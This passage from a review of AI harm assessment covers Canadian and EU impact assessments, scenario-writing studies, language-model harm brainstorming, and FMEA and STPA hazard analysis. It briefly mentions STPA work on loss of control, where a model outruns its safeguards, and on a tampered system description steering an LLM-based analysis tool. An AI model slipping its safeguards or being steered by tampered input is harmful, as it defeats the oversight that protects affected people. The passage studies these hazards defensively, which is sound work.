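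The format is part of the problem, because only nine of the 65 risk questions call for a long answer, which leaves officials little space to explain how a system works in practice. The assessment also repeatedly mentions documents that the public cannot see, such as those on tests for bias. Das and colleagues report that the department consulted academics, immigration lawyers and the office of the privacy commissioner, but mention no consultation with applicants. Lawyers who see many refusals would know a lot about them, but might know less about what applicants go through while they wait.

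### Impacts and harms

The department and the applicants could both be right, because they were describing different things. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that people construct an "impact" when they design an assessment. The designers choose an effect they can define and measure, then treat the measurement as a proxy for harm, whether or not it is a good one.

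The Montreal AI Ethics Institute illustrates the argument with face recognition. A company might decide that its system's accuracy for young Black women must be within 10% of its accuracy for older white men. The impact is the size of that gap, which doesn't measure the harm to a woman whom the system repeatedly fails to recognise, such as her distress or the money she loses. The company could even meet the target without helping anyone, by making the system less accurate for older white men.

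In the visa case, the department judged effects on people's rights by the power to refuse an application, so software without that power appeared to have little effect. But a delay, like a refusal, could leave the pregnant applicant to give birth without her parents there.

Assessors should still measure impacts, because an engineer can reduce a difference in error rates and a regulator can check the result, while neither can do much with an instruction to prevent distress. However, an organisation may choose the measure that is easiest to collect, meet it, and then report that it has dealt with the harm. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* avoids merging impacts and harms by listing "impact" and "harms and redress" as separate components of an assessment.

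This gives participants a more useful job than commenting on a finished form. They are often the best people to say what the harm consists of, and an assessor can then look for a measurement that follows it closely. Visa applicants might have asked the department to track how long people in each group waited and how many missed the event they were travelling for. The department could get waiting times quite easily from its own records, but it would have to ask people whether they had missed an event.

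### How many assessments exist, and what they can draw on

Canadian departments have published few assessments. Nearly half of them evaluate systems that the immigration department uses, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. Canadian officials told the group that IT departments had often carried out the earlier assessments, and that quality improved when lawyers and specialists in the service joined in. These colleagues may know things that a computer scientist who can describe the algorithm accurately does not, such as how a late payment affects a family.

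In November 2025 the Canadian government released its first register of AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies, and found few signs of completed assessments. It also cites a count of 303 automated tools, of which only 4%, or about 12, had a public assessment from government.

It is hard to tell how much of this is non-compliance. About 86% of the systems in the register are for government staff, and many of these translate documents or search files, so the directive may not apply to them. Of all the systems in the register, 44% were still in development. The OECD describes the register as an early version that the government assembled from existing sources, including published assessments. According to *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, departments had until 24 June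 2026 to make older systems comply with the directive, so some missing assessments may have been published since. A fair test of compliance would compare the published assessments with a list of the systems that needed one, which the register does not provide.

The register shows how much departments depend on suppliers. Outside vendors developed 38% of the systems, and Microsoft alone supplied 46 systems. An official assessing a vendor's system has to rely on what the developer discloses, which is often not much.

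In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released general-purpose models, and 248 later sources, most of them by outside researchers. They looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each report on each topic from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result properly).

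The developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and the outsiders' evaluations scored 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the method. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for each topic, so nearly all of them addressed it, whereas a developer's report scored zero for every topic it left out. The scores also measure how much a report disclosed, so a bad evaluation can score well if it is detailed.

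The change over time is more worrying, because it compares developers with developers. Reports on the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 for environmental costs, while reports on 11 models three years later averaged 0.18. Reporting on bias also fell, although it recovered somewhat in the last quarter of the study. Developers used to report energy use, so they clearly know how. One said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or "if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they do not want to look bad. The researchers conducted only ten interviews, but these are consistent with the decline.

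Outsiders with access to a model can test it for bias, but they cannot find out how many people labelled its training data or what those people earned. Only about 8% of developers' reports contained anything about this. An official in Ottawa who has to answer such a question about a purchased system will probably not know the answer, and under the Canadian rules an unknown answer gets the lowest score.

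### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some *deployers*, the organisations that use an AI system rather than develop it, to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights, such as privacy and protection from discrimination, before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

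The systems it covers come from Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment, education, public benefits and border control. Many harmful uses fall outside the duty. A private retailer that screens job applicants with AI has a high-risk system but does not have to carry out this assessment. The pharmacy chain probably wouldn't have to either, because answering customers' questions about medicines is not on the list.

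A deployer has to describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain.

Article 27 has no points or levels, so a deployer can't use good record-keeping to offset a danger to applicants, or lower a score through ignorance. Asking for specific risks of harm to specific groups is also closer to what Metcalf and colleagues want than asking whether an impact is moderate or high. But in Canada a high score automatically brings stricter duties, while an alarming description under Article 27 triggers nothing comparable, because the system already counts as high-risk under Annex III.

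The assessments also have different readers. Canadian departments must publish theirs, along with the peer review findings, before launch. Article 27 requires deployers to notify a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Unlike a member of the public, an authority can demand answers, but applicants may never see what the deployer wrote about them.

Deployers may also lack the skill to write a fundamental rights impact assessment. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) found that many organisations that develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess risks to rights systematically. Awareness had grown a little since the agency's research in 2020, but existing assessments still did not cover these risks systematically, and FRA called for templates, examples and training. Mantelero (2024) had already proposed elements for such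 a template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*. On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published an official draft, with questions that follow the structure of Article 27. Its notice, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks for deployers willing to try the draft on one of their own systems. These trials could show whether two officials assessing the same system would identify the same risks.

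### What the July 2026 amendment changed

Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July. The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as toys, begin on 2 August 2028.

Only the earlier date matters for Article 27, because the article covers only Annex III systems. It is in section 3 of Chapter III, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, explains that the amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of that chapter to December 2027 for those systems. The Commission confirms the December date. The amendment therefore delays the duty by 16 months.

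The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that would enforce the rules. Article 27 had a similar problem, since even the draft template came out more than three months after the original deadline. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and criticises the amendment for mostly postponing them without fixing them.

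Until December 2027, a benefits office can start using a new system without an Article 27 assessment, so someone who applies for benefits that year may be subject to a system that has not had one. The office may still have to examine some of the possible harms, because EU data protection law requires a separate assessment when an organisation processes personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk.

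### Assessment by choice

Organisations outside these rules can use ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025 that gives guidance on how to assess the effects of an AI system and its foreseeable uses on individuals, groups and society, when to do so during the system's life, and how to document the results. It is broader than both Article 27, which concerns rights, and the Canadian questionnaire, which concerns government decisions. The pharmacy chain could apply it to its chatbot, but the standard consists of recommendations, so the chain would decide which effects to examine and whether anyone outside the company should read the result.

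Some companies carry out impact assessments on a large scale. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues describe conducting 107 of them with teams that build recommendation, personalisation and subscription systems at one large online platform. They warn that the industry has no common standard for this work. Without one, outsiders learn very little from a company's statement that it has "completed an impact assessment", which could refer to months of research or an afternoon spent filling in a form.

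### What a form adds to asking people

A questionnaire covers topics that workshop participants may have no reason to raise. Parents in a workshop about the pharmacy chatbot would probably talk about doses, not about who can read the stored conversations. The requirement to identify affected groups can also draw attention to people who will never attend, such as the non-users who suffer most of the reported harm from generative AI. But an official who correctly identifies a group without having met any of its members may still guess wrongly about what would hurt them.

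A written assessment also leaves a record. Das and colleagues could compare the immigration department's judgement of "little to no impact" with applicants' accounts because the department had published it. Workshop participants may remember the warnings they gave, but a company can dispute their memories more easily than a published answer.

Canadian departments must review their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's functions or scope change, and the Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems at Levels III and IV or in fast-changing settings. EU deployers will have to update theirs when they consider that something in the description is out of date. Repeated review is an advantage over a single round of workshops, whose participants usually aren't consulted again. But a review prompted by a change depends on somebody noticing the change. If a supplier updates a model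 without telling the department, the functions may look the same, and the next scheduled review may be a year away. Monitoring the system in use can help if the results reach the people who maintain the assessment.

Neither system guarantees that affected people will take part. The preamble to the AI Act suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, but Article 27 does not require it. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, calls for funding for public participation and for ways to challenge an assessment's results. Both seem necessary, because most people who must give up a day's wages to attend won't come, and those who do can't achieve much if the deployer can record their objection and proceed anyway.

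In the heating-grant example, officials could answer all 106 questions honestly without learning that many applicants have no savings and buy fuel a week at a time. An applicant could tell them that if a January decision comes three weeks late, the household goes three weeks without heat. The officials could then start measuring waiting time and check it again at every review.

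## Writing scenarios of use and harm

The heating-grant applicant who describes three weeks without heat is telling a short story in which a household applies, the decision comes late, and the fuel runs out. Scenario writing collects many such stories, often before a system is in wide use. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to military and policy planning in the 1950s. Scenario writing can reveal harms that no form covers, but it cannot show how often they will happen, and even years later it can be hard to tell whether a story was good foresight.

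### How a scenario study works

Researchers first fix the technology and the time frame, because scenarios about different technologies or periods would be hard to compare. In *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023), scenario writers described how generative AI could harm the news five years in the future in the country where they lived.

The writers then read a short background sheet that explained what generative AI could do, such as summarise an article or create a video. It listed three weaknesses: inaccurate answers, an inability to cite sources accurately, and bias.

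Each participant then wrote a story of about 300 words, with a time and place, characters who wanted something, and events that led to harm. The participants lived in the EU and belonged to three groups: news consumers, content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and technology developers. People in a trial run had found it hard to imagine unfamiliar characters, so Kieslich and colleagues told participants to write about someone from their own group. The researchers paid £11 a story, plus £2 for the 10% of stories they judged most creative, specific, believable and plausible.

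The researchers discarded 20 of the 156 stories because they were off topic and another 17 because they showed signs of haste or of a chatbot's help. That left 35 by news consumers, 41 by content creators and 43 by developers.

The researchers then *coded* the stories, labelling each passage with the kind of harm it described. Two of them separately labelled the same 30 stories, then agreed on a common set of labels. One of them labelled the rest, adding a new label whenever none of the existing ones fit. The researchers could then compare the groups.

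Labels leave out much of what makes the stories useful, including whether malice, carelessness or economic pressure caused the harm. "Inaccurate news" could mean that a propagandist faked a video, an editor trusted the software too much, or a reporter knew the software was unreliable but feared losing his job to faster colleagues. A fact-checking tool might help the editor, but it would do little for a reporter who has no time to use it.

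### Plausible rather than probable

Each added detail makes a story less likely. Suppose a parent writes a story in which the pharmacy chain closes its night desk, parents turn to the chatbot instead, the chatbot tells a father to give his child the adult dose, and he follows its advice. If each step has an even chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has about a 6% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the writer adds the name of the town, the chance falls to almost nothing. But the pharmacy chain has still learned that the chatbot may be most dangerous at night, when no pharmacist is there to correct it.

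Researchers judge scenarios by their plausibility, meaning that each event could follow from the last, given what people know about the technology and the institutions around it. A critic can look for a step that could not happen, such as a retail chain selling a medicine it is not legally allowed to sell. The *Guidebook on Scenario-Based Sociotechnical Envisioning* describes the aim as imagining possible outcomes that can guide action now, rather than predicting the future accurately.

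Plausibility is a loose standard. Kieslich and colleagues accept that their writers' stories are not always technically, legally or socially plausible. Stories that contradict each other can also all be plausible, so a company cannot use plausibility to decide which harm to prevent first.

### What the news writers foresaw

The 119 stories contained 50 specific harms, which the researchers grouped into ten themes. Worse journalism appeared in nearly every story, usually as errors, sensationalism or bias. Lost jobs and fake news were also among the most common harms.

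The groups had different worries too. News consumers wrote most about well-being, for example a person who becomes depressed after being harassed with faked images. Content creators gave the most detail on how journalism could get worse. The idea of hackers breaking into news organisations came mainly from developers. Some Polish writers connected AI with disinformation about Russia's war on Ukraine, but there were too few of them to compare countries properly.

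These differences are hard to interpret because the instructions also gave each group a different main character. News consumers may have written about depression because they know that harm best, or because they were told to write about a news consumer. The sample was also narrow, since 106 of the 119 writers were white and about 70% had a degree.

None of the stories mentioned the environmental harm of AI, which experts' lists often include. Kieslich and colleagues think this was partly because the task directed writers towards the media. They conclude that scenarios should complement experts' lists, not replace them.

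The writers also judged one remedy, a rule in the draft AI Act requiring labels on AI-made content. In every group, the most common view was that it would work well. But 11 content creators expected it to achieve nothing, compared with seven developers and five news consumers. Sceptics thought that readers would stop noticing the labels, as smokers do with warnings on cigarette packets, and that people who spread fake news would ignore the rule. The groups differed by only a few people, but the objections are useful however few people raised them.

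### What chatbot users hoped for and feared

For *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), 106 people in the United States wrote stories about the future of personal chatbots. This time they could describe good effects, bad effects or both. The table shows how many stories contained each kind.

| | For individuals | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable effects | 47 | 5 |
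| Undesirable effects | 40 | 26 |

Many writers expected chatbots to help people personally, by saving time at work or keeping them company. Hardly anyone foresaw a benefit for society, and about a quarter foresaw harm, such as mass unemployment or more misinformation. If the writers are right, people will keep using chatbots that they think are bad for society.

Most of the feared harms could happen even if the chatbot made no mistakes. People might lose the ability to write or think for themselves, or stop talking to one another, because the chatbot worked well enough that they no longer made the effort.

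Some harms appeared in only one story, including a decline in religion and a fall in the birth rate as people became more isolated. Kieslich and colleagues value these rare ideas and suggest following them up, for example by talking to faith groups. That seems sensible, because we can't tell from the count alone whether a harm is merely odd or everyone else overlooked it.

The counts also don't show how often harms will happen, because they reflect only what the writers thought of and chose to write about. Of the 106 stories, 40 described harm to individuals, but this does not mean that 38% of users will be harmed, or that any one harm has a 38% chance of happening.

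The group differences in this study are weak evidence. White writers described undesirable effects more often than the others did (59% compared with 44%), which surprised the researchers because AI systems have often discriminated against people of colour. This was the only statistically significant link in 18 tests, which compared nine characteristics, such as age, income and interest in AI, with both desirable and undesirable effects. At the usual 5% threshold, about one of those tests would look significant by chance. Kieslich and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and the sample as too small.

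### What a background sheet can and cannot do

Many people know little about how AI works, and a sheet can give them enough facts to write a believable story. But they can't ask it questions, as they could ask a designer in a workshop. It also can't help a developer understand what a newsroom is like, and the difficulty people had in the trial run was closer to this lack of understanding.

A sheet also goes out of date. The one for the news study described AI in 2023, and the stories were set in 2028. By 2026, chatbots that search the web routinely cite their sources, though not always correctly. A story that depended on chatbots being unable to cite sources would already look dated, but one about an editor who cuts staff to save money would not.

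The larger worry is that the sheet influences what people write. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, warn that biased instructions can lead to equally biased stories. Their two studies hint at this. The news sheet listed inaccuracy, poor citation and bias, and all three appeared in the stories. The chatbot sheet also listed privacy, and several writers described privacy violations. Privacy is not among the 50 harms in the news study, but the subject could explain the difference, since people tell chatbots private things. Writers in every group also thought of job losses, which were not in the news sheet's list of weaknesses. Giving different sheets to randomly chosen halves of a group would show how strong the effect is.

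### Stories borrowed from the news

Ideas that writers did not get from the sheet may have come from the news. Kieslich and colleagues were not surprised that all three groups raised disinformation and job losses, since both were common topics in public debate. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzed English-language news from 27 countries and found that, of six risk categories, societal risks received the most attention and environmental risks the least. Consistent with this, the news scenarios did not mention environmental harms.

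A scenario that repeats news coverage can still be accurate, since newspapers may cover job losses precisely because they are likely. But a developer who reads the news learns nothing new from it. The useful parts of a scenario are details the writer could not have found in the news, such as how a particular newsroom stops checking facts when a competitor publishes first.

Stories probably suit some harms better than others. They need characters and events, so a faked video that ruins a politician in a week makes a better plot than a data centre's electricity use over ten years. Kieslich and colleagues cite research finding that decision-makers take a scenario seriously when it has compelling characters and a plausible plot. Such a scenario helps when a real danger would otherwise be too dull to attract attention, but it can also draw money towards a rare harm with a memorable victim.

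Writing a vivid scenario may help the writer foresee harms. *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia et al., 2026) reviews psychological research on why people foresee some harms badly. People think more abstractly about things that are distant in time or uncertain, and they tend to neglect rare disasters. Having to name a person, a place and a sequence of events may counteract the abstraction. It does less to correct the neglect of rare disasters, especially when the researchers pay extra for stories that seem believable.

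### Asking language models for harms

A language model can list possible harms far faster than people can write stories. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) is an early tool for doing this. It starts with a grid whose rows are people the software could affect and whose columns are things it might do wrong, once or repeatedly. For hiring software, the rows might be the applicant, the hiring manager and the applicant's family, and one column might be rejecting a qualified person. For each cell, the tool writes an unfinished passage, which might read "You are an applicant whom the software has wrongly judged unqualified. This could harm you because…" Paid online workers and GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, then completed the passages.

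The researchers tried this on five imaginary systems, for hiring, lending, diagnosing disease, moderating social media and checking employees' messages for toxic language. They collected 4,113 answers from GPT-3 and 98 workers, and only 7% were nonsense or described no harm. GPT-3's answers dealt more with poor service and lost opportunities, while the workers' answers dealt more with legal trouble, damaged reputations and stereotypes. For the message-checking system, the workers' answers covered an average of 13.7 kinds of harm per stakeholder, GPT-3's covered 14.1, and the two sets combined covered 19.2.

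Some of that gain came from collecting more answers. The workers and GPT-3 each gave three answers per cell, so the combined list drew on six. Six answers from workers alone would probably also have covered more than three did. Still, the workers and GPT-3 wrote about different kinds of harm, which suggests that using both was worthwhile.

*AHA!* also provides experimental evidence on steering, which the scenario studies lack. In its hiring and lending examples, passages that named a harm, for example by ending "you may experience financial strain because…", produced significantly more answers about lost money and opportunities. Since half a sentence had this effect, a page of background material probably would too.

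The grid makes the user less likely to overlook people, because it requires them to consider an applicant's family as well as the applicant. But the user has to choose the columns, and the columns here cover only errors by the software. They would miss the harm that San José's residents feared, which was that software would correctly find people living in vehicles.

Buçinca and colleagues showed the results to nine specialists in responsible AI, who found harms and stakeholders they thought they would have missed. The specialists also pointed out that somebody now had to read and judge a very long list. They disagreed about whether a team should see the list at the start or only after thinking for itself. Showing it later seems better, since a team that starts with a long list may stop looking for what is not on it.

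Fröhling and colleagues ran a more recent test focused on systemic risks, meaning harms that spread widely through society. They used the Futures Wheel, an exercise in which participants start with an invention and repeatedly ask what would happen next. The inventions were a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead person, and an imagined app for end-of-life guidance. AI agents did the exercise 30 times for each invention, and the researchers reduced the results to 103 systemic risks. Forty-two experts and 42 laypeople, some of whom could ask an AI for suggestions, did the same exercise and produced 89 risks.

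Specialists then rated both lists and judged far fewer of the human participants' risks to be systemic, as few as 24% in one comparison. They considered the experts' risks less sweeping but more likely than the agents', and the laypeople's risks were more emotionally charged. This is fair evidence that current models can list broad social consequences that people tend to miss in a single session.

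But the comparison probably overstates how well the agents did. Their list had already been filtered for systemic risks, and different specialists rated the two lists. When seven leading specialists looked at 85 of the agents' risks, they added 19 of their own, so the agents had missed some too. Most importantly, the raters were giving opinions about harms that mostly had not happened. A model trained on much speculation about AI may be very good at producing risks that sound right to specialists who have read the same speculation.

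### Scenarios in official risk assessment

Kieslich and colleagues developed their method in response to four faults they see in impact assessment. In their view, whoever runs an assessment decides which harms matter, ordinary people rarely take part, harms that are easy to measure crowd out others, and the law often requires assessing only known risks. They call the method scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning, where "sociotechnical" means that it looks at people and technology together. In a later paper, *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026), they propose adding it to systemic risk assessments and provide a guide for officials who want to use it.

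The EU's Digital Services Act already requires such assessments from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to CMPF, a research centre on media freedom, the law does not define systemic risk but lists four areas of it: illegal content, fundamental rights, elections and public debate, and a fourth that includes public health and the protection of children.

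Such broad areas let a platform look for whatever would embarrass it least. Stories from users could make the search more specific by suggesting what to measure. If several teenagers wrote about a chatbot that kept them talking until three in the morning, the platform could check its records for how many young users were active at that hour, which the stories alone would not show.

A company that chose the writers and wrote the background sheet could still keep awkward subjects out of the stories. Kieslich and colleagues think that companies' goodwill will not be enough and want lawmakers to require methods like theirs. They concede that the method can be expensive and gives no standard measure for comparing companies. Payments to the writers may not be the main cost, since 156 stories at £11 each come to about £1,700 and someone also has to read and code them all.

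Most research does not follow these proposals. Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 computing papers from 2015 to early 2025 that used scenarios to explore new technologies. The number of such papers rose from about two a year up to 2020 to 15 in 2024. But the papers' researchers mainly aimed to anticipate threats in only ten cases, and to learn what people needed or valued in 22. In 21 papers they merely consulted participants, usually about stories that experts had written, and participants controlled the process in only five.

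### What would count as success

Barnett and colleagues found five aims in those papers, and none was to check old scenarios against later events. Kieslich and colleagues leave validating their news scenarios to future research and suggest that experts or the public could rate how plausible, severe or likely the scenarios are. Such ratings could remove impossible scenarios, but they would compare opinions with other opinions rather than with later events.

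Checking stories against events requires a rule for when a story has come true. Requiring every detail to match is too strict, because each added detail makes a story less likely, which is why the father's overdose had a chance of only 6%. Requiring only the theme to match is too lenient. For example, writers in 2023 foresaw fake news, and plenty has appeared since, but they could already read about faked videos when they wrote.

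Whether a scenario counts as having foreseen a harm depends on how closely it must match what happened. Under a loose standard, "information chaos", one of the harms in the news study, might count as foreseeing the flood of machine-written security reports at the curl project. A strict standard would require a story in which a small team has to read so many worthless submissions that it stops accepting them from anyone. The strict standard is more useful because a project that had read such a story could have prepared for the problem.

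A fair test would therefore check whether a story and an incident share the same mechanism, meaning who did what to whom and why it caused harm. The judges should compare the stories with a list of harms compiled from newspapers of the same date, without knowing which list each harm came from. They would also have to count the incidents that resemble none of the stories, since the method is supposed to prevent these failures of imagination.

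Even this test would count some good scenarios as failures. If a newspaper reads a scenario and keeps its fact-checkers as a result, the harm may never happen. Incident databases rely on news reports, so they would also miss many slow harms and favour writers who follow the news.

The news scenarios are set in 2028, so researchers still have time to agree on the rules before they know the results.

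## Hazard analysis and expert estimates of likelihood

Scenario writers describe the harms that occur to them, and nobody can tell from their stories which harms they overlooked. Aircraft and nuclear engineers try to avoid such gaps by going through a system in a fixed order, so that they consider every part or every decision at least once. Researchers have adapted two of these engineers' methods to AI. Both produce lists of hazards, and somebody then has to judge how likely each hazard is to hurt people.

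### Going part by part

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists everything a part of a system has to do, or every step in a process. For each item, the team works out how it could go wrong, what would cause the failure and what would follow. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports that engineers have used the method on the space shuttle and in American nuclear plants.

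The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a "risk priority number" and deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

This number can mislead. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies FMEA to a clinic that uses AI. Its frequency scale runs from failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases to failures in more than 5%. If those ends score 1 and 10, a failure at the top is at least 500 times as common as one at the bottom but scores only ten times as high. Severity has a similar problem. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot very rarely gives a fatal dose (10 × 1 × 5 = 50) and constantly gets the shop's opening hours wrong (2 × 10 × 5 = 100). A team that ranked failures by this number would fix the opening hours first.

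The list of failures is more useful than the ranking, especially if it covers more than the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists mislabelled training data, changes in connected software, staff who trust the output too readily, and confusion about whom to tell when something looks wrong as possible failures. But a team that looks only for failures can miss harms that happen when nothing has failed.

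### Starting from losses

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is meant to find those harms. It builds on the work of Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), her main claim is that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component.

Analysts start by listing the losses they want to prevent. A loss is any harm to something stakeholders value, so it can be a missed rent payment as well as a death. They then identify hazards that could lead to those losses and draw a diagram of who controls what. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program. It acts on something below it in the diagram, such as a payment system, and receives feedback about the result.

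Next, the analysts ask when it would be unsafe to give each action in the diagram, withhold it, give it at the wrong time or stop it too soon. For each unsafe action, they work out how it could happen and write a rule, called a safety constraint, to prevent it.

### A benefits office

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI assistant that reads each claimant's file and drafts a decision, which a caseworker approves or changes. One loss is that an eligible person goes without money for food or rent. The hazard is a wrongly refused, late or interrupted payment. In the diagram, managers set the caseworkers' targets, caseworkers control the payment system, and the assistant gives caseworkers information.

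| Question | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Unsafe to give? | The caseworker approves a refusal for someone who is eligible |
| Unsafe to withhold? | The caseworker never approves a correct award |
| Unsafe at the wrong time? | The caseworker approves a correct award after the claimant has been evicted |
| Unsafe to stop too soon? | The office stops payments before it has decided an appeal |

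The refusal in the top row can happen as follows. A cleaner loses her job and posts her dismissal letter to the office the same day. The office meets its target of scanning letters within five working days, but the assistant reads her file three days after she posts the letter, when the file still shows last month's wages. It drafts a refusal because those wages are above the limit. The caseworker compares the draft with the file, as the procedure requires, finds that they agree and approves the refusal, so the payment system pays her nothing.

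The assistant applied the rules correctly to the file, the caseworker skipped no step, and the post room met its target, but the cleaner still has no income. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a control loop can produce an unsafe action and a loss even when every component operates properly.

A test of the assistant's accuracy would count this draft as correct. An FMEA could easily miss the problem too, since scanning a letter on the fifth day is not a failure. In STPA, the analyst asks what the caseworker would have to know to approve a refusal safely, and notices that the diagram shows no way for the caseworker to learn about unopened post. The constraint might be that nobody can approve a refusal while a letter from the claimant is waiting. A better model would not help, and the assistant's speed may even have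 created the hazard, if human drafters used to take two weeks to reach a file and the letter was in it by then.

Finding such cases takes a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a system with only five components and 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. It proposes using language models to help write them. That adds another system that can go wrong, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a tool of this kind. The hazards it found include an unlogged model call, a report sent out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

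### What happened when people tried these methods on AI

In 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose jobs involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The researchers explained FMEA and STPA and asked how each might work on the systems the participants assessed. They strongly agreed that both methods would give useful structure to work that was often improvised. They saw that FMEA offered no systematic way to consider how people interact with a system. Many liked that STPA starts with stakeholders and what they could lose.

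Some interviewees, however, could not see how to list the functions of a large model, or how to draw a diagram for a system with no defined use. Scoring likelihood was another worry. One research scientist said of future risks that "you don't know if it's 10% likely, 90% likely". These were first impressions from interviews of about an hour, and only two of the 30 interviewees were engineers, so the study is better evidence of whether companies would accept the methods than of whether the methods find harms.

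Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, went further and carried out STPA on three systems:

- a Dutch program that warns doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection;
- a Canadian program, still in development, that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human in the loop;
- image generators that artists use to sketch out videos.

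The researchers concluded that the steps of STPA apply to AI but need adapting, more so for opaque models than for simple ones. The method helped them find hazards that build up from several separate issues and connect each harm to somebody who could reduce it. The analyses varied in depth. For the insulin system, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months, whereas the sepsis analysis relied mainly on one meeting and a published paper. The researchers judged their own results and did not compare them with another method's findings or with later accidents.

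*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to the most capable general-purpose models. It analyzes a hazard in which a model is more capable or autonomous than its safeguards allow for. One resulting constraint is that the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. This constraint is sensible, but the developer still needs a reliable way to measure what the model can do, which STPA does not provide.

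### The performance a task needs

An analyst can find 80 ways a tool could cause harm without asking whether anyone should build it. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) propose asking that question before development starts. A team estimates how well a model would have to perform to be useful and avoid harm, and how well it is likely to perform given the available data. If the likely performance is clearly below what is required, the team should change or drop the idea.

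The researchers developed this approach from 774 cases: 261 in which AI had caused harm, 64 widely used applications and 449 industry case studies. From these they made seven three-by-three grids. The main three are for judging whether the model will perform well enough, whether it will perform worse for some groups, and how bad its errors will be. The other four help a team make those judgements and cover data quality, facts missing from the data, how many errors users expect and tolerate, and how easily people can detect and repair errors.

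Their clearest comparison is between two programs in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's Family Screening Tool uses public records to predict whether a child will enter foster care within two years, and hotline workers see the score when they decide whether to investigate a report of maltreatment. A mistake could contribute to splitting up a family or leaving a child in danger, so the tool has to be excellent. It probably won't be, because the records are patchy, often out of date and biased against poor families. The county's Hello Baby program makes a similar prediction from similar records, but uses it to offer help to parents of newborns. Parents can decline, and every family can get basic services anyway, so a mediocre prediction is good enough.

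Thomson Reuters sold two products that offer another comparison, close to the benefits example. One flags suspicious financial transactions, which a professional can then review. The other, Fraud Detect, looks for fraud in benefit claims using less reliable sources, such as social media and credit reports. Saxena and colleagues, citing earlier accounts, write that Fraud Detect left about 600,000 people in California without essential services.

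Saxena and colleagues already knew how the systems had turned out when they placed them on the grids, which weakens their argument that people could have foreseen these failures. It is much easier to call a system's data inadequate after it has failed. A fairer test would give teams a mix of old proposals, with the names and outcomes removed, and check whether their grids identified the ones that later caused harm. The approach also leaves out deliberate misuse, the most frequent cause of the generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues studied.

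### Turning hazards into likelihoods

An FMEA team gives each failure a rough score for how often it happens, but STPA leaves likelihood out. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts STPA to systems that learn by trial and error, describes STPA as a worst-case method. An office with money to fix three of its 80 unsafe actions needs some idea of which are likely.

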